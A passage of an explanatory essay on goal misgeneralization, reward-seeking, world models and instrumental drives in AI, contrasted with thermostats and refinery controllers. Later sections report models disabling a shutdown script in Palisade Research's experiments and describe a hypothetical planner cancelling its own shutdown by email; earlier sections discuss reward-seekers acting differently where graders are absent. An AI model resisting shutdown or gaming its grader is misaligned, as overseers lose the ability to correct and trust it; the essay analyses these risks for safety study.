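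A learned system can therefore acquire the wrong goal in two ways. The designer may write a reward that measures the wrong thing, as in Wiener's war game, which is like setting a thermostat's dial to the wrong temperature. Or the reward may be right and the network may still learn to pursue something else. A thermostat can't fail in this second way, because it compares the measured temperature directly with the dial setting, with no learning process in between.

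### Goals that agree on every training case

A video game might start a character at the left of each level and give 10 points for reaching a coin at the right-hand end. One policy heads for the coin wherever it is, while another runs to the right and ignores the coin. If both avoid obstacles perfectly, both score 10 on every level.

Now suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of levels have the coin somewhere else, and that the policy that runs right bumps into it by accident with probability $q$. The policy that seeks the coin still averages 10. The other averages $10(1-\varepsilon) + 10\varepsilon q$, so the gap between their scores is

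$$10\,\varepsilon\,(1-q).$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, the gap is zero, and adding more levels of the same kind would not change that. The score then does not distinguish between the two policies, so which one training produces depends on other things, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

Tests of ordinary controllers have the same limitation. In steady weather, an engineer could not tell a heater with a fixed offset from one with an integral term by testing them, although only the second adjusts to a frost. But the engineer could read the two rules and see which one has the integral term. With a network, the engineer can print out every parameter and still not know whether the network has learned to seek coins or to run to the right.

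### The CoinRun experiments

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to demonstrate this failure in neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Its main example is CoinRun, a game much like the one above, with enemies and obstacles on the way to the coin. A program generates new levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few routes. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

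Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than they calculated an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin had some effect on its behavior.

The failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. By the formula above, a policy that only ran right would have lost at most 0.2 points from an average of 10, so a small difference in score was enough to change what the agent learned. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had created the problem, and a designer who hadn't noticed that the coin was always on the right would have no reason to move it.

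A little variety in training was not always enough to teach the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Two more games show how hard it can be to guess what an agent will learn. In one, the mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape, though nothing in the training reward favoured either. In the other game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, which required keys. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so the supply of keys limited how many chests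 it could open. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

Unfamiliar conditions can also make an agent incompetent, so that it gets stuck or wanders about. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about outcomes that an incompetent one would not cause by accident.

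"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" bases its formal definition on two possible explanations of a system's behaviour, that it is an agent pursuing some reward function or that it is a device following a rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system scores badly on the intended reward but its behaviour is more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The paper tests this definition in a small grid. A policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be was classed as an agent with probability above 99.9%, compared with 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

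One objection is that nobody can infer a learned goal from behaviour, because any set of observations fits many goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that their CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, so they made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. This is evidence that the wall was not its goal, but other explanations remain, including that the agent had no goal and only a well-trained habit of moving right.

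The permeable wall also showed that two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin. An estimator of future reward, trained alongside the policy on the same reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, while the policy went straight past them. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimates. It is not obvious which substitute should count as the agent's goal. The formal definition does not settle such cases in practice, because it needs a list of candidate goals with a probability for each and soon becomes impossible to compute in large environments.

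The objection seems right about the labels, and "the agent wants to go right" may be only a convenient summary. But the agent left the coins behind, whatever we call its goal. If behaviour cannot reveal a system's goal, good behaviour in testing also cannot show that the goal is the intended one. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for people who want to certify a learned system than for those who worry about it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) introduce their experiments on reward-seeking with the coin agent, as an example of right outputs for the wrong reasons. A reward-seeking system conditions its behaviour on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

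### Which goals training favours

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often, such as collecting keys when each chest needs a key. They compared this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

In the maze experiment in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the agent learned simpler policies first. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Early in training the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Its shortfall from the best possible reward fell in steps, while a measure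 of the policy's complexity rose in steps. Further training corrected the wrong goal because many episodes exposed it, whereas no training level in CoinRun exposed the agent's wrong goal.

A formula from evolutionary biology describes how training can spread a habit that nobody rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each output a score $s$ for some trait, such as agreeing with the user. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training update multiplies the output's probability. The average of $s$ was $\mathbb{E}[s]$ before the update and is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$ after it, where both averages use the old probabilities. Probabilities always sum to one, so $\mathbb{E}[\omega] = 1$, and the change is

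$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

This is the main term of the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait. A second term matters only if the update changes how an output scores on the trait. Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with the user, and an update makes each of these 1.2 times as likely because they also tend to be correct. The share of agreeing answers rises to 48%, even though agreement was not part of the reward.

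Soubki and colleagues first checked the formula in a simulation with 8,192 combinations of prompt and response. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. To measure sycophancy, they replaced one wrong suggestion with another and measured how far the model's answers moved towards the new one. The formula closely accounted for the measured changes.

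That agreement is less surprising because the equation is an identity. Calculating $\omega$ requires the model's probabilities after the update, so the equation shows where a change came from but can't predict it before training. Predicting it would require knowing in advance which traits will be correlated with reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same problem. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues hope that developers who can identify the pressure behind a misaligned trait can remove that pressure instead of suppressing the trait. They also see measurement as a way to test claims about what training favours, which researchers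 have so far mostly argued about in words.

*Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, asks when reward-seeking in particular would spread. A model can earn high reward without any concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every training situation. Suppose, though, that it reasons about how to get reward on a small fraction $p$ of attempts. Those attempts earn $A$ on average and the others earn $B$, so the expected reward is

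$$pA + (1-p)B.$$

Training increases $p$ as long as $A$ is larger than $B$. But while $p$ is small, nearly all the practice goes into ordinary skill, so $B$ may catch up before $p$ has grown much. The outcome can change when there are many kinds of task. If reasoning about reward carries over from one task to another and ordinary skills do not, every task adds to the growth of $p$, while each ordinary skill has to improve on its own. Reward-seeking then wins if there are enough tasks, and the rarer it was at the start, the more tasks are needed. According to the post, the details should not be taken too seriously, since the model divides all attempts into two types and makes other unrealistic assumptions.

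If this is even roughly right, it complicates the lesson of CoinRun. Placing coins at random helped because it created levels where running right scored badly. No training level can penalise a skilled reward-seeker in this way, because a reward-seeker does whatever scores well. When the reward measures what the designer wants, a reward-seeker and a system with the intended goal score the same throughout training, and they behave differently only where the grader is absent or easy to fool. More varied training could therefore remove goals like "run right" but favour reward-seeking, which is harder to detect.

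Training is far from certain to produce reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats it as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and says that intended motivations may do nearly as well with techniques such as inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions to fit what the reward encourages. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, reinforcement learning tends to amplify habits that are already strong, so earlier training affects which habits grow. Much of this work is theory or small experiments, so it is better evidence about how a goal could spread than about which goals the largest models have.

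Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that learned goals may end up close to the intended ones. Image generators learn what human faces look like from examples and almost never leave out the nose. A system that learned human values equally well might be close enough, and more data should bring it closer. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal. The 2% result in CoinRun is consistent with Grace's argument. The original coin agent is not, because it fitted its training levels almost perfectly and failed only when a correlation from training no longer held. People judge generated faces by their resemblance to the training data, so the analogy is weakest when conditions differ from training, which is when goal misgeneralization occurs.

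### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

An ordinary controller, like a learned system, can fail while still operating competently, as an accident on 25 February 2009 shows. A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, with the autopilot following the glide path to the runway and the autothrottle managing engine thrust. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, then showed −8 feet. AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* reports that the true height was about 1,950 feet.

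The autothrottle then entered "retard flare", a mode meant for the last moments before touchdown. It reduced both engines to idle, according to the Board's conclusion as reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network. The autopilot raised the nose to stay on the glide path. Dekker (2023), in a report on the human factors, writes that "the autothrottle was trying to land; the autopilot was trying to fly." The aircraft slowed almost to a stall and crashed short of the runway, killing nine people.

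The autothrottle was intact and carried out a normal landing procedure correctly, but nearly 2,000 feet too high. It gave no obvious sign of trouble. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records that the altimeter system classed the false reading as valid and logged no error. The crew had noticed problems with the left altimeter earlier in the descent, but Dekker notes that no indication in the cockpit was unique to the landing mode. The automation was only one cause of the accident. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the Board blamed a "convergence of circumstances", in which air traffic control brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, and the crew neglected or dismissed signs that they should abandon the approach.

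So automated systems have already acted competently towards the wrong end. The 737 MAX crashes, in which flight software acted on false sensor readings, are later examples. People who supervise AI agents can learn from flight 1951 how easily a crew overlooks a machine that is smoothly doing the wrong thing.

The autothrottle's error had a different source from the CoinRun agent's. The autothrottle received a false altimeter reading, but its rule was appropriate for the height indicated. With a correct reading, it would have kept holding the selected speed. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin without any false reading, even though the coin was on the screen, the reward was right and every component worked as designed.

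The written rule also made the fault traceable. Investigators could follow the error from the altimeter to the landing mode and then to the engines, and the flight recorders showed that the altimeter had malfunctioned twice before. The Board could then urge Boeing to emphasise procedures that warn against using the autopilot and autothrottle with a faulty radio altimeter during approach and landing. Langosco and colleagues had no written rule to read, so they inferred what the agent had learned by moving coins and opening walls. Their remedy was to train again on different levels.

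However, the people who need to understand a rule may not, even when it can be inspected. The pilots' manuals had no procedure for errors in the radio altimeter system, and their training had not given them enough detail to see why the fault mattered. A written goal helps engineers and investigators a great deal, but it was little help to this crew in the time they had.

The automation record is therefore some evidence about how often machines act competently on bad information and how often their supervisors notice. It is much weaker evidence about how often a system will pursue the wrong goal when its information and reward are both right, because a machine with a written setpoint cannot fail that way.

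### Whether controllers settle and maximizers do not

A goal's form can matter as well as its origin. *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of blog posts by Slime Mold Time Mold, argues that reward maximizers are inherently dangerous because no amount of reward is enough for them. A controller tries to bring an error to zero and can stop acting when it gets there. In the blog's example, a postal AI rewarded for each package it delivers would try to deliver packages forever. One that minimizes delivery time might stage a coup to stop people posting packages, but would then stop acting.

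The contrast is between maximising a quantity that has a limit and maximising one that does not, rather than between minimising and maximising. A controller that minimises the squared error $e^2$ also maximises $-e^2$, which cannot exceed zero, while a count of delivered packages, like the output of Wiener's bottle factory, has no obvious limit. But many rewards are also limited. For example, a CoinRun agent can earn 10 points on a level, and then the level ends.

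Even with such a limit, a system may not settle. A heater too weak to reach its setpoint in a frost runs at full power until the frost ends. Slime Mold Time Mold concedes another exception for controllers that regulate a rate of change. A greenhouse controller set to double the number of plants every week has zero error only if the number keeps doubling, which multiplies it more than a thousandfold in ten weeks.

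A reader's comment on the post raises a more serious difficulty. If an AI can work out that it should stop people sending packages, it might also work out that it should take control of as much matter as possible, to make sure that nobody ever sends one again. The same worry applies to a thermostat that can plan. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the boiler will fail and leave the room 10 degrees too cold. The expected squared error is $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$. A backup boiler that cuts the chance to 0.1% reduces the expected error to 0.1, and a second backup reduces it to 0.01. The error never reaches zero, so a planner that ignored the price of boilers would always have a reason to buy another. If each boiler cost the equivalent of 0.5 units of error, a planner that took the price into account would buy one backup, which saves 0.9, but not a second, which saves 0.09.

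An ordinary thermostat doesn't buy spare boilers because it can't predict breakdowns or buy anything, not because it has a setpoint. The good record of controllers with setpoints is therefore weak evidence that a capable planner would be safe if engineers gave it a setpoint, though a target with a limit and a penalty for using resources would both help.

Slime Mold Time Mold responds to the worry that AI will seek power by pointing out that people and other animals regulate many quantities, such as warmth and food, and do not spend all their spare time gathering resources. This shows that capable systems can stop seeking more when they have enough. But some people do seek power without an obvious limit, and the post says that AI built on the same principles as humans could be very dangerous.

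The argument also assumes that a system trained to maximise reward will itself try to maximise reward. The coin agent is a counterexample because it ran past the only thing in the game that gave reward. The training procedure maximises reward, but the policy it produces may try to maximise reward, try to maximise something else or be a collection of habits.

### From a thermostat to a utility maximizer

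Grace places these possibilities on a spectrum from a thermostat to a utility maximizer, which always takes whatever action best promotes its goal, given its beliefs. No physical system can be exactly a utility maximizer, because the calculation is intractable. Grace calls machines that push towards a goal without being utility maximizers "pseudo-agents". The simple thermostat is followed by one with a better algorithm for adjusting the heat, and then by one that also controls the windows. A system much further along keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire.

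All these machines have the same goal, which would be harmless in an ordinary thermostat. They differ in how many ways of achieving it they will find and use. A system's place on this spectrum does not depend on where its goal came from. A coin agent with the wrong learned goal endangers no one because it can only move around a game, but a system that finds and uses a very wide range of methods could do great harm with a setpoint its owner chose deliberately.

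Grace doubts that AI has to become a utility maximizer. A large set of "if this, then do that" reflexes could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do it. In 2022, Grace guessed that the training of the time produced something closer to this than to a maximizer. Buyers want systems that can pursue an objective on their own, but they also want predictable ones, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. If utility maximizers tend to cause damage whenever someone specifies the goal slightly wrong, developers have a commercial reason not to build them.

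A common reply is that inconsistent systems will notice and correct their inconsistencies, and so become more like maximizers over time. Grace accepts that there may be some pressure of this sort, but gives an example in which a correction leaves a system's preferences circular. The system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and corrects this by valuing them equally. It now treats bananas and pears as equal, but still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas.

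Grace also suggests that the spectrum may need more than one dimension, since a system's consistency in ranking its options could vary separately from its tendency to modify itself. Systems also differ in reach. A thermostat has no information about boilers, research or mines, and a machine would need to predict how these would affect the temperature of one room to get from the thermostat to the mining empire.

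## Planning with a learned model of the world

Machines that plan by predicting the results of their actions are older than modern AI. Engineers at Shell Oil first used model predictive control in 1973. In *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, Qin and Badgwell (2003) counted more than 4,600 applications by 1999. About two thirds of those that vendors had classified by industry were in oil refining.

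### Two minutes in a refinery

A catalytic cracker breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Carbon builds up on its catalyst, and a vessel called the regenerator burns the carbon off with air. Qin and Badgwell describe a simulated controller for a regenerator. The controller adjusts the flows of feed oil, recycled oil and air to control two temperatures and the composition of the waste gas.

The model usually comes from tests on the plant itself. Engineers step each input up or down 8 to 15 times, monitoring the plant day and night for as long as 15 days, and fit formulas to the way the outputs respond. Once in service, the controller repeats one calculation, typically every minute. Let $y$ be an output such as a temperature, $y^*$ its target and $\Delta u$ a change in an input. In simplified form, the controller looks for the changes that minimise

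$$\sum_{j=1}^{P}\left(y_{k+j}-y^{*}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}\left(\Delta u_{k+j}\right)^2$$

while keeping the inputs and outputs within limits that engineers have set. The predictions run $P$ steps ahead, a distance called the horizon. The plan contains $M$ changes, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for abrupt ones.

In an example with invented figures, the regenerator is at 700 degrees, the target is 708 and the upper limit is 709. In the model, each extra unit of air raises the temperature by 4 degrees after one minute and by 6 in total after two, with no further effect. A controller that looked only one minute ahead would add 2 units, bringing the temperature to 708 after one minute but to 712, above the limit, after two.

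Suppose the controller looks two minutes ahead, plans a single change of $u$ units and ignores the penalty for abrupt changes. It predicts temperatures of $700+4u$ and $700+6u$. The sum of the squared gaps from the target is smallest at about $u=1.54$, but that would take the vessel to 709.2 degrees, over the limit. The controller therefore adds 1.5 units, for predicted temperatures of 706 and 709. A minute later the thermometer reads 705 instead of 706. The controller lowers its later predictions by 1 degree, so its forecast for the next minute becomes 708, and it leaves the air unchanged.

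This is planning in the ordinary sense, since the controller compares possible futures and picks an action for its later effects. But it plans only over the inputs engineers have listed. If an operator takes manual control of a valve, or the valve's own controller fails, the planner removes the valve from that list, treats its position as a disturbance, like a change in the weather, and works with the remaining inputs. Some products switch themselves off at once if a critical measurement fails.

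### A broader model and an open list of actions

These controllers also use models learned from data, so learning a model does not set AI apart from them. The refinery's formulas come from data, and some industrial planners used neural networks in the 1990s. Of the 93 applications with nonlinear models in Qin and Badgwell's survey, 49 came from two vendors whose products contained neural networks. One of these products calculated how reliable its network was. When conditions moved outside the range of the training data, it gradually turned the network off and used a simpler linear model instead.

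The bigger change is that the model can cover more than one system. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses "world" to mean knowledge that is useful across many environments and tasks, not a model of one system for one application. Internet text describes events, actions and their consequences, so a network that learns to predict text can pick up some of this knowledge without anyone choosing the variables. It may learn how a company approves a purchase or how an operator reacts to an alarm, whereas the refinery's model represents the operator's actions only as unexplained changes in a valve.

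An agent's actions are also harder to list than a controller's. "Open the air valve to between 40% and 60%" describes everything a controller can do with the valve. A developer can restrict an agent to a few tools, but if one of them is email, the agent can write to a supplier, a regulator or the person who runs the server. A list of permitted tools is therefore much less informative than a list of permitted valve positions.

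A task such as "increase this company's sales" also doesn't come with a planning horizon. Refinery engineers generally choose one long enough for the effects of the planned moves to settle. They also compare the model's predictions with the real plant's behavior before they let the controller act on them. Qin and Badgwell warn that, even then, simulation tests usually cannot cover every scenario. For a model that covers people and institutions, there is no agreed set of scenarios to start from.

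### The good regulator theorem

Many discussions of world models go back to a theorem that seems to make the thermostat a modeller as well. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in some state $S$, a regulator that responds with an action $R$, and an outcome $Z$ that depends on both. They call a regulator successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy:

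$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild, and a room reaches 20 degrees if the heating is on in cold weather and off in mild weather. A regulator that turns the heating on only on cold days gets 20 degrees every day, so the entropy is 0. One that tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat leaves the room at, say, 12 degrees on a quarter of all days, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits.

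The proof generalises this example. If a regulator's actions in the same state sometimes led to different outcomes, it could shift some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one. That always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not the best possible. An optimal regulator must therefore get a single outcome in each state. If several actions would produce that outcome, choosing among them at random adds complexity for no benefit. So the simplest optimal regulator always does the same thing in the same state, and its action is a function of the state:

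$$R = h(S).$$

Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system and conclude that good regulation requires one. But the function can be very simple. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that a regulator may do the same thing in every state and still satisfy the theorem, if that happens to keep the outcome steady. A thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit also scores well on entropy, which measures only how predictable the temperature is. Despite its title, the theorem does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

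In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says the original paper on the theorem has perhaps the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has seen. The proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so the regulator has nothing to work out, and a device that copied the state to its output could count as a model. Wentworth repairs this, but the repaired theorem shows only that the regulator behaves as if it first worked out the state and then acted on it, and its internal process might be different.

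Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator does need to store a model. It must make the best possible decisions, and its information must arrive in at least two parts, so that it has to remember something from the first. It must store no more than it needs. The later information must determine which of many problems it faces, and these must be varied enough that any difference in what it could believe about the system would matter for at least one of them. Under these conditions, what it stores must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system. A thermostat only ever faces one problem, so it doesn't need to store a model. The number of different problems a machine has to solve also matters in later theorems.

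In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a replacement theorem that covers all good regulators, but they change what "having a model" means. They start with a set of good conditions, such as a room between 19 and 25 degrees. A machine is a good regulator if there is a collection of good joint states of the machine and its surroundings that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then attribute to the machine, in each of its internal states, the belief that the surroundings are in one of the conditions paired with that state in the collection.

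For example, suppose the room is between 19 and 22 degrees whenever the heater is on and between 21 and 25 whenever it is off, and that the thermostat keeps the temperature within these ranges once it is there. An observer can interpret the thermostat as believing "19 to 22" while the heater is on and changing its belief to "21 to 25" when the heater goes off. The theorem guarantees that such beliefs always update consistently and that, according to those beliefs, the machine's actions keep its goal satisfied.

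Virgo and colleagues stress that such a model depends on the observer as much as on the machine, and that it may be trivial. Even a doorstop counts as having a model, with a single belief that never changes. At the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. If even a doorstop has a model, having one cannot be what makes AI different from a thermostat. AI might instead differ in how much its internal state reflects about its surroundings, and in how many goals that information can serve.

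### What success at varied goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result for agents that succeed at many different goals. They assume that the world has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, that its rules never change, and that the agent can see which state it is in. Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. A goal has depth $n$ if the agent must achieve as many as $n$ things in order. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

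Anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ whose error is at most

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a lever opens a gate 35% of the time. Before pulling it 20 times, the agent must commit to the gate opening either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. With $k=6$, an optimal agent commits to "more than 6", which has a probability of 58%. With $k=7$, it commits to "at most 7", which has a probability of 60%. Because the agent switches at 7 out of 20, we can infer that the lever's probability is about 0.35. An agent with no information about the lever would pick the less likely result too often to succeed. More pulls give a finer estimate, which is why deeper goals require a more accurate model.

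For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 0.75 at depth 2, 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. The bound at depth 2 is no constraint, since an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. At depth 1,001, even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent must encode the probability to within about 0.07.

Rare events are an exception. Suppose an action causes an accident one time in a thousand. With $\delta=0.1$ and a depth of 101, the bound is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability of the accident itself. An agent could treat the accident as impossible and still meet the standard. A system can therefore be competent at long tasks and still have a poor model of the rare events that matter most for safety.

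A second theorem covers an agent whose goals concern only the result of its next action. Even if it always chooses the best action, its choices don't narrow down any of the probabilities, because the same choices would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same effects, whatever their probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a world model only when it pursues goals that take several steps.

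This fits the history of control. A proportional-integral thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees for months without a figure for how fast the walls lose heat. It can pursue only one sort of goal, so it is not a counterexample to the first theorem. It could not, for example, follow an instruction to warm the room twice, let it cool, and then reach 18 degrees by the more reliable of two routes.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. None of the agents met the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals at every depth tested. Even so, the method recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that the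 result does not depend on near-perfect agents, although an office or a market has far more than 20 states.

The original proof also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two results always does at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing.

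Cifuentes points out an odd consequence of the extension. Even if all the states look identical to the agent, the theorem implies that it encodes how they lead to one another. This is possible because the goals in the proof refer to the true states, and the agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, after which it can achieve the goals by wandering at random. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, it might need no model of the hidden world. The theorem might also be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long. The extension therefore gives weaker support for a claim about real agents, which usually have deadlines and have to work from what they can observe.

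### From encoding a model to using it

Neither version of the theorem shows that an agent plans. A hypothetical table that listed the best action for every goal and every history would never simulate anything, yet the same method could recover the world's probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Such a table would be too large to exist for any interesting world, so a compact network that does as well probably computes something more like a prediction. This inference is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

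Looking inside networks gives better evidence. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. In Sokoban, one wrong push of a box can make a level impossible to finish. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity where it would later move and which way it would push the boxes. The plans the researchers found became more accurate when the network had extra time to compute before moving.

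Because the researchers train the probe too, it can be unclear whether the information was in the network or came from the probe. Richens and colleagues raise this problem about such methods in general. Bush and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity to represent a different route. The network then tended to follow the new route, which is good evidence that the plan was guiding its moves.

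Language models also prepare for words they have yet to write. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" as a possible last word for the second line before the model had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". The model had therefore begun preparing a rhyme before it reached the end of the line.

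Both of these plans are short and concern a small, tidy world. An agent can make a longer plan by writing it down, because the text stays in its context and influences later steps. This counts as planning if the agent's actions depend on the text, whether or not anything similar happens inside the network. Current systems therefore seem to plan with learned information. The theorems are little help in judging how well these systems model people and institutions over long periods, because institutions change their rules and no agent can observe all of their state.

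Richens and colleagues infer from their result that no agent can be reliably competent at long tasks in a domain too unpredictable for anyone to learn a good model of it. This would limit what an AI system could achieve by planning in politics, for example. However, the limit would apply to people too, and a system might need only a slightly better model than theirs to prevail over them.

### Steps that serve almost any goal

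Planning matters for safety partly because of an argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). Whatever a system's goal is, it can usually achieve more of it with more resources and less of it if someone turns the system off. A good enough planner should therefore seek resources and avoid being turned off, even if nobody gave it either goal. Researchers call such steps instrumentally useful.

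The predictive heater shows how this could happen. Its penalty is the squared gap between the room's temperature and 20 degrees, added up hour by hour. A caretaker turns the heating off from 10 in the evening until 6 in the morning, leaving the room 5 degrees too cold on average. For simplicity, we can treat the gap as 5 degrees throughout, which gives a penalty of 25 for each of the 8 hours, or 200 in total. If the heater's model included the caretaker, and the heater could cancel the caretaker's instructions by email for a penalty of 1, a planner with a 12-hour horizon would send the email at 8 in the evening, because 1 is less than 200.

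Whether the heater tries to avoid shutdown depends on its planning horizon, model, available actions and cost function, not on planning alone. With a horizon of one hour, the plan would end before the caretaker arrived. If the model left out the caretaker, the heater could not predict the shutdown, and without an email account it could do nothing to prevent it. If the cost function counted only the hours in which the heater was running, being off would add nothing to the total, so sending the email could not lower it. Getting itself turned off might even give the heater the lowest total, since running can only add to it.

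The claim that staying on would be useful for *most* goals usually rests on counting outcomes. Suppose turning an agent off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it bring about any one of nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, staying on is best for nine goals out of ten. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove more general results of this sort in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* for optimal policies in environments with certain symmetries.

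The argument is weakest in its step from possible goals to actual ones, because training does not select goals at random. A developer can reward a system for stopping when asked, and a goal such as "finish this report unless someone tells you to stop" is compatible with a requested shutdown. The nine-in-ten figure would not apply to a system that had learned such a goal. But a system that had learned only "finish this report" would have a reason to stay on, and the two goals produce the same behaviour on every training task that nobody interrupts. The argument is therefore strongest when combined with goal misgeneralization.

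Resources raise a similar issue. In the earlier example, a realistic price stopped the planner from buying more and more boilers, but only because the planner paid it. If other people pay and their money is not counted in the planner's cost function, the planner has no reason to stop at one boiler.

Some experiments with language models fit the argument. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Palisade Research (2025) gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. Some models sometimes disabled the script, in some cases even after being told to allow the shutdown. Either a plan to keep working or a simpler habit of removing whatever blocks a task would explain this. Reinforcement learning could encourage such a habit by rewarding finished tasks. The difference may not matter much at first to someone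 trying to stop the machine. It matters more for predicting what the machine would do in an unfamiliar situation, because a planner could find new ways to avoid shutdown, while a habit might not carry over.

A planner can also be more cautious if its world model includes people, because it may predict that they would retrain or replace it if it resisted them. Whether that makes the system safer depends on what it does when it predicts that nobody will notice.

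### Why refinery planners do not resist shutdown

Qin and Badgwell describe thousands of planners in their survey, but no case of one trying to keep itself running. They were not looking for such cases, but there are good reasons to expect none. A refinery controller's model contains temperatures, flows and pressures, but no variable for the operator's decisions. The controller can only change the inputs on its list, within fixed limits. When an operator takes a valve away from the controller, its next calculation uses a list without that valve, so it cannot evaluate any plan to get the valve back.

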